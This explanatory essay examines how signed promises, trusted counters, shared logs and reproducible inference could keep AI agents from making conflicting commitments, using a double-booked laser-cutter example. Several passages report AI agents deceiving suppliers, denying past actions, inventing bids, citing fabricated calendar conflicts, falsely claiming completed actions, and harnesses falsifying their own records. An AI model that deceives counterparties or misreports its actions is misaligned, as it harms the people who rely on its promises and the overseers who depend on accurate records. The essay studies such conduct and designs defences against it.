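Adding witnesses brings back some of the traffic that TrInc removed from PeerReview. Witnesses also detect most forks only after they have happened, unless recipients wait for the witnesses' signatures before acting.

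## How could an AI agent be held to one public account?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by sending messages, placing orders or running programs. Organisations increasingly let their agents deal with agents that other organisations run. An agent that offers the same goods to two customers resembles a faulty leader that sends conflicting proposals to two replicas, because each recipient gets a coherent account and neither sees the other's. The devices and logs that restrain the leader could also restrain the agent, but someone first has to decide what corresponds to a machine, a message and a context identifier in the agent's case.

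### From replicas to agents

| In a replicated system | For an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Replica | An agent with a registered signing key |
| Message | A statement or promise signed with that key |
| Context identifier | A matter on which the agent may make only one statement, such as who gets a certain machine on a certain date |
| Trusted component | A signer that holds the key and enforces the rule |
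| Other replicas | Counterparties, such as buyers |
| Witness | An auditor, or an independent party that compares logs |
| Byzantine fault | Any departure from the rules, whether the model deceives, an attacker has hijacked it, or its owner told it to cheat |

Buyers need a trustworthy list of which key commits which supplier, because a supplier with two keys could make one promise with each.

An agent's public key does not show which model the agent is running. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) give each agent an identifier that is the hash of its public key. They simulated a group of organisations whose agents exchange requests, and tested what happens when someone secretly swaps an agent's model for another. The key and certificate stayed the same, so every identity check passed, and the new model did its job normally, so its behaviour did not reveal the swap.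 The swap succeeded in every trial until they also checked that the running model matched the approved one, which stopped it every time. In the software they released, this check relies on a report from the computer that hosts the agent, so a dishonest host can defeat it.

One model can run in thousands of copies. If all of a supplier's copies have to use one signer, a promise by one copy limits what the others can sign. If each copy has its own key, the copies can contradict one another without any key signing conflicting statements. The non-equivocation guarantee therefore applies to a key, and the organisation that registered the key has to be accountable for its use.

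Agents also converse much more freely than replicas do. A supplier's agent could write "it's yours" in an unsigned chat message without involving the signer, so buyers have to rely only on signed promises.

### One hundred machine-hours, promised twice

Suppose a supplier's five laser cutters can each run for 20 hours on 12 March, for a total of 100 machine-hours. On Monday its agent promises all 100 exclusively to Alice. On Tuesday the agent promises the same 100 exclusively to Bob, who has never heard of Alice.

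If the agent only signs its promises, both signatures are valid and both buyers are satisfied. Unless Alice and Bob compare promises, they don't learn of the conflict until 12 March, when at least one of them gets no parts. As competitors, they have little reason to compare. If they do, the signatures prove to anyone that the supplier's key signed both promises, but Alice and Bob have to reveal their terms to each other.

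Suppose the supplier's signer numbers every promise consecutively, as MinBFT's device numbers messages, so Alice's promise is number 47 and Bob's is number 48. Before accepting, Bob asks for all the earlier promises. He sees either a gap where number 47 should be or a promise that already commits the hours, so he can refuse on Tuesday. Alice had no conflict to find on Monday, because Bob's promise didn't exist yet. If Bob accepts anyway, perhaps because the supplier offers to break its promise to Alice, she finds out only if she keeps reading new promises after her own.

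This protection reduces the supplier's privacy, because each new buyer sees what the supplier has promised to every other customer. The signer could bind a number to a readable resource and date, and to a hash of everything else. This would hide names and prices but still show how busy the supplier is.

Someone also has to act on what the sequence shows, and a language model may fail to. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a 2026 taxonomy of failures between agents with private information, found that agents often noticed a contradiction and did nothing about it. In one case, an agent running an escrow service logged conflicting tracking numbers but held the money indefinitely instead of refunding it. Bob would be safer if ordinary software checked the sequence and blocked the purchase.

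In a third design, the signer signs only one promise for each named resource and date. The buyers know in advance that a valid promise must carry the identifier "laser cutters, 12 March". The signer binds that identifier to Alice's promise on Monday and refuses to bind it to Bob's on Tuesday. Bob never gets a valid promise, and he doesn't learn who has the hours. Hybster takes this approach by fixing in advance which number belongs to which decision.

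| | Signatures alone | Counter with full sequence | One promise per resource and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the conflict | Alice and Bob, if they compare promises | Bob, if he checks every earlier promise | The supplier's agent, when the signer refuses |
| When | Possibly not until 12 March | On Tuesday, before Bob accepts | On Tuesday, before a second promise exists |
| What the parties disclose | Alice's and Bob's promises, to each other | Every earlier promise, to each new buyer | The naming rule, and that the date is taken |

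### What the third design asks of the device

If the supplier used a single counter that only rises, with its value standing for the date, it would have to sell its dates in order, because a promise for 20 March would prevent any later promise for 12 March. A separate counter for each date would avoid this, but buyers would again need a trustworthy way to learn which counters to accept.

It would be simpler for the device to store one bit for each resource and date, and to sign a promise only when it changes that bit from 0 to 1. Ten resources over a year need 3,650 bits, or less than half a kilobyte. The device must never lose this table or return to an old copy of it.

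To sell the hours to several customers, the supplier could give each cutter its own identifier, and Alice's promise would then use five of them. Cancellations are harder to handle because the device never changes a bit back to 0. The device could sign a second promise for the same date only after checking a release signed by Alice, but verifying customers' signatures would make it more complex and harder to trust.

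### Signed chains for tasks that agents pass along

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that applies signed hash chains to a related problem. In the systems it covers, each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another agent. Nobody plans the whole route, and no agent sees everything.

1. The user chooses a task identifier, a deadline and a list of permitted agents, and signs these together with the task as message 0.
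2. The agent at step i does what it can. It then signs a message with the task identifier, the step number, its result, the remaining work, the name of the next agent, and the hash of the previous message.
3. The next agent receives the whole chain. It checks the signatures, links, deadline and permissions, and rejects the message if it has already accepted that step of that task.
4. The last agent returns the finished chain to the user, who can give it to an auditor.

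The context identifier here is the task and step number. Laws and colleagues prove that if an auditor holds two different, validly signed messages from one sender for the same step of the same task, the sender is malicious, except with negligible probability. An honest agent accepts each step once and signs one message for it, so a second valid message would require a forged signature or two messages with the same hash.

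Under the theorem, an honest agent that loses its connection must not generate and sign its message again, because a language model that answers the same question twice will often word the answers differently, and the two signed versions could incriminate it. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, a design study of trade between organisations' agents, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) propose storing the exact bytes of each signed record and reusing them for every retry. An honest agent restored from an old backup could also incriminate itself, because the backup might not include everything it had signed.

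Suppose the agent at step 3 forks the task by sending different instructions to two successors. If both branches finish, the user receives two results for one task and can give both chains to the auditor. If one branch stops before finishing, the auditor can ask every permitted agent for all the chains it has seen. This reveals any branch that reached an honest agent, though that agent may already have acted on it. Laws and colleagues state that the protocol guarantees detection of forks but does not prevent them.

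They assume that users are honest, that malicious agents do not collude, that messages between honest agents arrive, and that everyone can trust the auditor. Most of these assumptions concern how the auditor obtains conflicting messages or assigns blame when a message goes missing. Once the auditor has two conflicting signed messages for one step, proof of equivocation depends mainly on sound cryptography and correctly registered keys.

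The theorem would not help an auditor catch the supplier. Alice's purchase and Bob's are separate tasks with different identifiers, so the promises do not conflict under the protocol's rules, even if one auditor holds both. For them to conflict, the supplier's messages would also need to carry "laser cutters, 12 March" as an identifier, with a rule that only one promise may use it.

### What the 98% figure measures

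Laws and colleagues also ran an experiment in which teams of four agents solved puzzles. Each agent held part of the information, and one randomly chosen agent was malicious. They report that their auditor correctly attributed 98% of attacks. This result is separate from the theorem, and none of the 13 attacks they tested was a fork.

Four of the attacks broke the protocol's rules, for example by rewriting the user's task. The agents' own cryptographic checks caught these every time, but could only narrow the blame to the sender or the receiver. If a receiver rejects a message, the auditor cannot tell whether the message was bad or the receiver is falsely accusing the sender.

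The other nine attacks followed the protocol. For instance, an agent could validly sign a wrong answer. A language model read the chain and named a culprit for these attacks. It was right about 97% of the time on average, ranging from 83% for agents that passed on false intermediate results to 100% for several other attacks. Combined recall, which measures how often the guilty agent was among those blamed, was 98%. Precision, which counts an accusation as half right if it names two agents and only one is guilty, was 83%.

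The language model also had an advantage that a real auditor might lack, because it was told that exactly one agent was malicious. It was also told to name one even if none looked guilty, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would accuse an honest agent when nobody had cheated. On seven of the attacks, its recall was 96% with the researchers' own instructions, but 64% with instructions adapted from earlier work on accidental failures. The proof from two conflicting signatures doesn't depend on anyone's choice of instructions.

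### Would the two promises ever meet?

If no device prevents the supplier from making a second, conflicting promise, somebody has to see both promises to detect the conflict. A shared log seems to make this possible, because Bob could look up what the supplier has already promised.

Eberhardt and Habiba examined such a log in an invented example, in which an airline needs 300 rooms after a flight disruption and negotiates with three competing hotels. All the agents can write signed records that others can retrieve and check. But no hotel may see another's offer or learn how many rooms the airline still needs, since it could then raise its price. The shared record therefore splits into three private threads, and only the airline can see all of them. Eberhardt and Habiba conclude that the record would split with any technology, because the secrecy is a business requirement. They do not extend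 the conclusion to organisations that cooperate on one deal and agree to share its records.

In the laser-cutter example, the supplier is in the airline's position. Only the supplier sees both Alice's thread and Bob's, so it is best placed to find its own double promise.

Eberhardt and Habiba's design guards against overselling. The seller runs a gateway, ordinary software that sits between its agent and its customers. The gateway confirms a booking only if A + q ≤ I, where A is the quantity already allocated, q is the new request and I is the total capacity. After Alice's booking, Bob's request would bring the total to 200 hours against a capacity of 100, so the gateway would close his deal without confirming it. When Eberhardt and Habiba removed the inventory check from a small formal model of the design, overselling became possible.

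They also require exactly one final decision for each revision of a deal, but Alice and Bob have different deals, so this rule alone would allow both promises. The seller also controls the gateway, and Eberhardt and Habiba acknowledge that an organisation that runs its own gateway can still sign false statements. In the terms Chun and colleagues used for A2M, the gateway protects against a faulty application, such as a confused or hijacked agent, but not against a faulty operator. Nobody has deployed the gateway, which is still only a specification.

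*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter gate. The agent must attach a proof that each action respects the agreed clauses, and the gate blocks any action without a valid proof. This could stop a double promise if a single gate covered the supplier's contracts with both buyers.

### Separate logs and their limits

Other designs let each organisation keep its own log. Nguyen and Husain's simulation used one log for all eight organisations, but they say a real deployment would have one for each. Alice's promise would then appear in her log and Bob's in his. The supplier's log should contain both, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log an operator controls may reveal tampering without removing the need to trust the operator.

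One remedy is for every organisation to publish digests of its log while keeping the contents private. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for investigating harm caused by groups of agents. Witnesses outside the agents record the agents' messages and other actions, and each organisation discloses its records only under legal process. The supplier could not rewrite its log once a dispute began, but Bob would learn of Alice's promise only after a court ordered disclosure.

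HANSARD's witnesses also number the messages in each communication channel separately, so a missing message leaves a gap in the numbering. But the supplier's channels to Alice and Bob could both be complete and still contain conflicting promises. TNIC has the same limitation when a host opens separate sessions to two recipients. HANSARD is only a design so far, and Sardianos and colleagues leave its overhead at realistic workloads as an open question.

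*NovaFabric* (2026) applies witness co-signing to the log of each customer's agents, and *AIREP* (2026) notes the known weakness that a dishonest witness can sign conflicting log heads. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log for agents on personal computers that handles about 400 actions per second, which should be plenty for an agent that has to wait for a language model. The paper lists forked logs as a threat but leaves the exchange of log heads and trusted hardware to future work.

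A log with no forks can still contain both promises. To catch the conflict, somebody has to read the log and know that the cutters can have only one exclusive customer on 12 March. Recording the agent's full conversations would make this harder, because users may legitimately change earlier parts of a conversation. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable transcripts, therefore does not use a purely append-only log, and two incompatible versions of a transcript are not automatically evidence of misconduct. A log of only signed promises would avoid this problem.

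A shared log could also hold only an identifier, such as "laser cutters, 12 March", and a hash of each promise. The supplier would have to enter both in a log that everyone sees, and each buyer would accept only a promise that matches the first entry for its identifier. Bob would see that the identifier was already in use, but not who had received the promise or at what price. This design discloses about as much as the third and needs no trusted device. However, the log's witnesses must prevent forks before buyers act, and competitors could still see which dates the supplier had sold.

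Whether anyone can impose such a rule depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems whose members accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can send all promises through one signer. A marketplace could require members to register a key and use a shared log. On the open internet, nobody can stop a supplier from creating a second key.

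### Putting agents in trusted hardware

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, the most complete proposal for running agents in trusted hardware. Omega, built for AMD processors and an Nvidia graphics card, places the agents and their language model inside a protected virtual machine so that the cloud provider cannot read or change them. Agents cannot reach the network directly. Every message to another agent or call to an outside tool passes through trusted software that checks it against a policy and records it.

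Omega addresses the gap between a key and a model with attestations that cover the model, the agent's code, the policy, the request and the result. Measuring the model took 15.6 seconds, but the system can reuse that measurement, and each new request and result added about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues used a protocol-checking program to prove that a valid attestation means a genuine Omega system produced the result.

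Omega also uses a trusted counter, but only to protect an agent's stored memory against rollback. Each application has one log, and a user receives only the part relevant to their own request, so Bob would not see what the agent had promised Alice.

The policy language comes closer to the third design. One example limits an agent to one purchase, so that a malicious instruction can't trick it into buying two guitars. However, the limit counts all calls to a function, and the supplier needs a separate limit for each resource and date. The supplier could also get around any limit by running two copies of the whole system, unless buyers knew which copy's key to accept.

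The published prototype lacks the isolation between privilege levels inside the virtual machine, so Bodea and colleagues estimated the overhead of that isolation separately. They also exclude physical attacks, which recent work has shown to be practical against this kind of hardware. This matters less if the supplier rents the server from a cloud company, because the supplier then has no physical access to it. Buyers would have to trust the cloud company instead. Chun and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement, with A2M run as an outside service.

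A small device holding the key and the table of used dates would be enough to prevent the double promise, even if the rest of the agent were unprotected. The language model outside the device could write anything, but it could not get a second promise signed. HANSARD proposes keeping its witnesses' keys in trusted hardware, but those witnesses record contradictory messages rather than refusing them. As of early December 2026, no published design for AI agents appears to use trusted hardware that signs only one promise per resource and date.

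### Have agents told counterparties different things?

There also appears to be no documented case of a deployed agent signing two incompatible promises about the same thing. The closest examples come from simulations, especially Vending-Bench, in which the testing company Andon Labs has AI models run vending-machine businesses for a simulated year.

According to the website Claude World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal, exclusive customer while also ordering from competitors, and obtained a 40% price cut. A signer that allowed one exclusivity promise per month would not have prevented this, because the model made only one such promise and broke it by placing other orders. A supplier that could read the full numbered sequence of signed orders would have seen the deception.

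Futurism reports that in another run, Claude directed competing businesses to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. A signature on the original advice would have been enough to refute the denial. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Its conduct contradicted its proposal, but it did not make a second, conflicting statement. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, a lie that a signer could faithfully record.

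Two studies found subtler discrepancies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes agents that named the true host in a message to their counterparty but entered a decoy in the official record. A signer would have blocked the second statement if both had needed the same context identifier. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents arranging meetings had a confidential reason for refusing a time. In 14 runs that the researchers examined closely, the agents instead cited a real calendar conflict, and in eight of these the agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had created the conflict.

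## What can a consistent record fail to show about an AI agent?

Suppose the laser-cutter supplier installs a signer that works perfectly, so no two buyers ever hold conflicting promises for "laser cutters, 12 March". The supplier's record is then consistent, but it may leave out things the agent did, or contain statements that the approved model never produced. The agent may also have promised the same machines under two names, or promised work that nobody will do.

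### Actions that never reach the log

Hash chains and signatures protect a log's integrity, so nobody can change a recorded entry without detection. They don't establish that the log is complete, meaning that it contains every relevant event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that integrity alone can never show completeness.

In Zhao's example, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. An auditor has to consider two possible histories.

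1. The agent sent emails a and b, both with approval, and logged both.
2. The agent sent a, b and c. Nobody approved c, and the agent left it out of the log.

The two logs are identical, so every signature and hash is valid in both cases, and any log head that an outside witness holds will match. An auditor who sees only the log must therefore give the same verdict on both histories. Since the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether it is true. The same argument applies whenever an unapproved email could go out without changing any record outside the firm's control.

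Proving the firm wrong is easier, because a single email refutes the claim if independent records show that the agent sent it and a complete list of approvals doesn't cover it.

A trusted counter can reveal some omissions from an agent's record, but not an email that never went through the counter, because the sequence then has no missing number. PeerReview's nodes require a signed log position on every message, but an ordinary mail server accepts email without one.

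### Twenty-eight false records

Zhao supports the argument with an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. They studied the harness, the software that calls tools for a model and usually also records what happened. They gave a coding harness called aider a hash chain over its own record, then made it falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced.

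The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because the harness computed it over entries that were already false. Dai and colleagues also kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded all traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed. When they compared the two logs in both directions, they found all 28 falsehoods.

This was the researchers' easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for comparing logs before the runs. The comparison then found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. An earlier test had flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers extended their list of exemptions.

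Harnesses also leave things out of their records when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, either for this reason or because it had rejected an argument in a call. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

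Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. The best AI reader flagged about half of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. A panel of human readers caught 37% of the altered records.

The second log has limits too. If a harness sends the model a false report that a failed test passed, the log of model traffic will also contain the false result. Dai and colleagues caught this in all 11 cases they constructed, but only because they had separately recorded whether the test program reported success or failure. They also assumed that whoever ran the second log was honest. If the operator is the suspect, somebody else has to hold a copy. The company that supplied the model can hold one for model traffic, and its stored copies of 708 calls matched the second log byte for byte.

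### Letting the receiver write the record

The supplier's model provider doesn't see which emails or orders finally go out, but the services that receive them do. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that these services write the record. In its protocol, Sello, a service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log with independent witnesses. The agent and its operator cannot forge the receipt because they don't have the service's key.

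Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time to reach a public log. A receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the action's size, because it contains only hashes of the action's input and output.

Figuera acknowledges several ways an owner could miss an agent's action. An agent that uses a service outside the scheme leaves no receipt, and a service can collude with the operator. The log could also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and all ten would pass every check. An owner can guard against withheld receipts by downloading the whole log or by having services publish to several logs. The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and none had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote the paper.

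Another approach is to block any action that has not yet been recorded. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, build this into a definition of agent nonrepudiation. The parties designate which kinds of action count, such as messages or tool calls. For each such action, the record must establish which agent acted, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the order of events. Nobody, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter any of these without detection. The record is complete by construction if no designated action can take effect before its entry exists.

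The supplier's signer already works this way for promises, as long as buyers ignore unsigned ones. For emails or deliveries to work the same way, they would all have to pass through a gateway. Keita and Homan's software records each action just before the agent's tools carry it out, but they concede that an owner could defeat it by tampering with the operating system.

### Re-running a language model

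A complete record may still contain messages that the approved program would never have sent. PeerReview and the translation of crash-tolerant protocols detect such messages by re-running the sender's program, which works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input.

A language model writes in short units called tokens. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and software picks one, usually with some randomness. Recording the seed of the random-number generator makes that randomness easy to reproduce, but the scores are much harder to reproduce because computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

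Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* that a tiny difference in the result can change one token, which becomes part of the input for every later token. The supplier's agent could therefore word a promise differently depending on how busy the server was.

The type of processor also matters. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), the same operation gives 0 on one Nvidia processor and 0.0020 on another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests that Yuan and colleagues ran on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Even with random sampling turned off, accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9%, and the outputs of models that reason at length nearly always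 diverged within about 100 tokens.

PeerReview could therefore permanently expose an honest agent as faulty over a rounding difference. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's design for settling disputes by re-running models, requires outputs to match bit for bit.

### The price of getting the same answer twice

The most direct solution is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version gave identical output in 1,000 runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Later engineering cut the overhead to about 34%. Making one request reproducible can also slow other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling ten ordinary requests that lost 56% of its throughput when an eleventh required reproducible output. It proposes generating text at full speed, checking it with a slower reproducible method, and redoing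 whatever differs, so the slowdown depends on how many requests require reproducible output.

CoRun keeps the fast calculations and pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. In one measurement, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with a fixed order of additions, and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun works best on a busy server, because with few real requests most of the batch is dummy entries. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixed arithmetic is not enough if the server's scheduling or stored intermediate results supply different inputs.

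An auditor may also have different hardware from the supplier. CoRun guarantees identical output only on the same hardware and software, and *BlockLock* (2026) treats each type of processor as a separate case. *Accelerating the Mitigation* instead restricts the arithmetic so that different types of processor give identical results. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) lets the original server run at full speed and has the auditor imitate its rounding in software, which worked for several Nvidia processors. This method requires enough detail about the original run, and the server must not use operations that combine numbers in an unpredictable order.

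Some auditors may accept an approximate match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model would choose using the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, this test almost perfectly detected when a provider had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. It adds no overhead for the provider. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses another statistic that tolerates rounding differences. These methods can catch a cheaper model, but a statistical verdict can be wrong.

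A cryptographic proof can show that a computation was done correctly without anyone repeating it. The method in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) took about 13.9 hours to run and prove one use of a 70-billion-parameter model, and checking the proof took 46.3 seconds. Even this method checks only a sample of the model's layers.

It may be more practical to treat each model response as a recorded input and re-run only the ordinary software around it. *NovaFabric* can replay an agent's run this way. It made no new model calls in any of ten test scenarios, but only two of ten tasks that used tools finished, because it did not substitute stored tool responses. The recorded model responses also need to be checked against an independent source, such as the provider's copies in Dai and colleagues' test.

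Exact replay would show that the approved model produced a promise, but not that the promise was acceptable. If the model tends to oversell, an exact copy of it will too.

### One machine, two names

The signer compares identifiers, not the things they refer to. Suppose the five laser cutters are the only machines in the supplier's Hall 2.

| Identifier | Promise | What the signer does |
|---|---|---|
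| "Laser cutters, 12 March" | All 100 hours to Alice | Signs |
| "Laser cutters, 12 March" | All 100 hours to Bob | Refuses |
| "Hall 2 machinery, 12 March" | All 100 hours to Bob | Signs |

Alice and Bob both hold valid promises for the same hours, even though the signer has met the formal definition of non-equivocation. The error is in what the agent asks the device to attest to, as it was with the BitTorrent peer that hid a piece.

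Replicas can work out the correct identifier for themselves. Buyers need something similar, such as a fixed register of everything the supplier may promise. The register might list "cutter 1" to "cutter 5" for each date, and buyers would reject any promise for "Hall 2 machinery" because that name is not listed.

The register's entries must not overlap. If it listed both "cutter 3, 12 March" and "cutter 3, morning of 12 March", the supplier could sell the morning twice. All buyers must also see the same register, or the supplier could equivocate by showing them different lists. A log with independent witnesses could hold the register, and a rule could forbid new names for dates already on sale.

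None of this proves that the register matches the machines in the workshop. The supplier could list a sixth cutter that doesn't exist, or list one machine twice. Somebody would have to inspect the machines and match each entry to a serial number. A marketplace could pay for such inspections more easily than a single buyer could.

Digital goods are easier to name. NovaFabric identifies files, models and datasets by a hash of their contents, so renaming a file doesn't change its identifier. This doesn't work for a machine-hour, because only its description can be hashed, and that hash changes whenever the wording does. Even a file gets a different hash if somebody changes one unimportant byte.

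It also helps to let ordinary software derive the identifier. In Zhao's email example, the mail gateway computes each attachment's hash itself instead of relying on the agent's description. A supplier's gateway could similarly read the machine numbers and dates from the order. Deals need to be identified as carefully as machines because, as Eberhardt and Habiba note, an agent's valid authority to make a deal doesn't show which version the agent later accepted.

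### Statements that everyone saw

An agent that tells every buyer the same falsehood does not equivocate, so a consistent record can still be false. A signature makes the statement hard to disown but adds no evidence that it is true. Reid and colleagues make this distinction for agents' records of their own actions, and *NovaFabric* warns that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. A receiver's record can be compared with statements about the past, but not with a promise about something that hasn't happened yet.

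*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep promises that everybody has heard. Nine models played six simple games, such as sharing a fishery that collapses if the players catch too much. Each model saw every player's public promise, including its own, and then chose its action privately. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Every player had seen the same announcements, so the broken promises did not involve equivocation.

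However, the researchers had assigned the promises, so the models were breaking commitments they had not chosen. The games were also played only once, with no penalty for breaking a promise. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how often a commercial agent would break a promise it had chosen to make, but it shows that making a promise public is not enough to make a model keep it.

Agents also abandoned plans they had negotiated themselves. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents discuss how to divide limited resources before each placed an order. If their combined orders exceeded the supply, neither earned anything. An AI judge found abandoned agreements in 17.1% of 2,880 rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds when the agents ordered too much.

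Some agents forgot a division they had proposed and worked out a new one. Others switched to a more profitable order after their partner had agreed. Yao and colleagues suspect that the models lose track of which resource and quantity they committed to. For one pair of models, they revealed each agent's projects to the other, but abandonment fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. The judge agreed only moderately with human readers, so these rates are approximate.

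A signed promise could help with this kind of failure if ordinary software compared it with the agent's order and blocked the order if the two differed. The software would need to check every order, because an agent that has lost track of its promise will not request a check.

### Promises that were empty from the start

Some promises are already impossible to keep when an agent makes them. A chatbot may say "I'll remind you tomorrow" when it has no scheduler and will not run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested this with 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. When four small open-weight models had no tools and no information about their own limits, they promised something they could not do in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%.

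The larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of cases, mostly because it declined such requests. It also judged the responses, including its own. Human checks suggested that it flagged too many failures, but the small models' failure rate was still at least 31.5% after discounting the likely false alarms.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. They told the model what it could do after its reply, gave it explicit rules about promising, or checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones.

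| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in wrongly refused requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Give rules | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

Checking and rewriting the reply worked best, but it makes the reply honest without fulfilling the promise. A model that had forgotten to set a reminder withdrew its promise but still did not set the reminder.

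Unlike a broken promise, an empty one can be detected immediately by checking the agent's tools and what it did in that turn. The supplier's signer could therefore refuse to sign a delivery date until the production schedule confirms a booking. That would stop the agent from promising work it had not arranged, but the supplier could still cancel the booking the next day. Buyers would then need a remedy outside the record, such as a deposit that the supplier forfeits if it doesn't deliver.

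The supplier might also say its agent had no authority to promise the hours. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a signature can prove that the holder of a key signed, but not that any person understood or intended the result. Buyers could ask for a person's approval of the specific machine, date and price, recorded by a system the agent doesn't control. Otherwise they need a contract that makes the supplier liable for whatever its registered key signs.

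## Would non-equivocation help groups of AI agents agree?

The laser-cutter supplier's agent made promises to outsiders. Agents may also have to agree among themselves, for example on a delivery date that several organisations must share, and this is much closer to what replicas do. Trusted counters let replicas agree in smaller groups, but they would help agents that can't agree only if equivocation were the obstacle. In the experiments published so far, groups of language models mostly failed to agree for other reasons.

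### Stalling when nobody lies

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer one number to another. Each round had two steps.

1. Every agent sent all the others a proposed number and a short justification.
2. Every agent read the proposals and voted to stop or continue.

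The game ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. This condition is a form of strong agreement.

Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games with no faulty agents, using groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open-weight models. Only 41.6% of the games succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell with group size, from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen. In most of the failures, the agents ran out of time, which is a loss of liveness.

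The wording of the instructions mattered too. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of games when the instructions included a warning that some agents might be malicious. Without the warning, it succeeded in 75.4% and took about half as long, although none of the agents was malicious in either case.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four faulty agents to a group of eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B, and told the faulty ones to disrupt the game while appearing cooperative. Even one faulty agent sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents rarely settled on a bad number; as before, they usually ran out of time.

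These faulty agents could not equivocate, because the simulation made them send the same message to every recipient. They also could not forge or block messages. The group therefore had everything a perfect trusted counter provides, plus guaranteed delivery, and still failed. Nor could the faulty agents keep the game going by refusing to vote. With four of them in a group of twelve, the eight honest agents were exactly the two-thirds needed to end it.

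A few lines of ordinary code would have done better. Every agent received the same list of numbers in the first round, so each could have adopted the middle number (or the lower of the two middle ones). Without faulty agents, this would have succeeded in all 600 games after one round. With a faulty minority, the honest agents would still always have agreed, though sometimes on a number that only a faulty agent had proposed. The models had no such rule. Their instructions were to look at what most agents were proposing and to help the group converge.

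In the theorems, a machine is correct only if it follows the protocol, so an agent that doesn't follow it is faulty even if its instructions are harmless. A group of eight supposedly honest models may therefore contain more faulty members than any protocol can tolerate, even before an attacker joins.

### Failure within the safe range

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) compared a similar game directly with the classical limit. They used 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, in a fully connected network. With 15 honest agents, the limit of n ≥ 3f + 1 allows up to seven faulty ones, since 15 + 7 = 3 × 7 + 1. The honest agents only had to hold the same number after a fixed number of rounds, whoever had proposed it.

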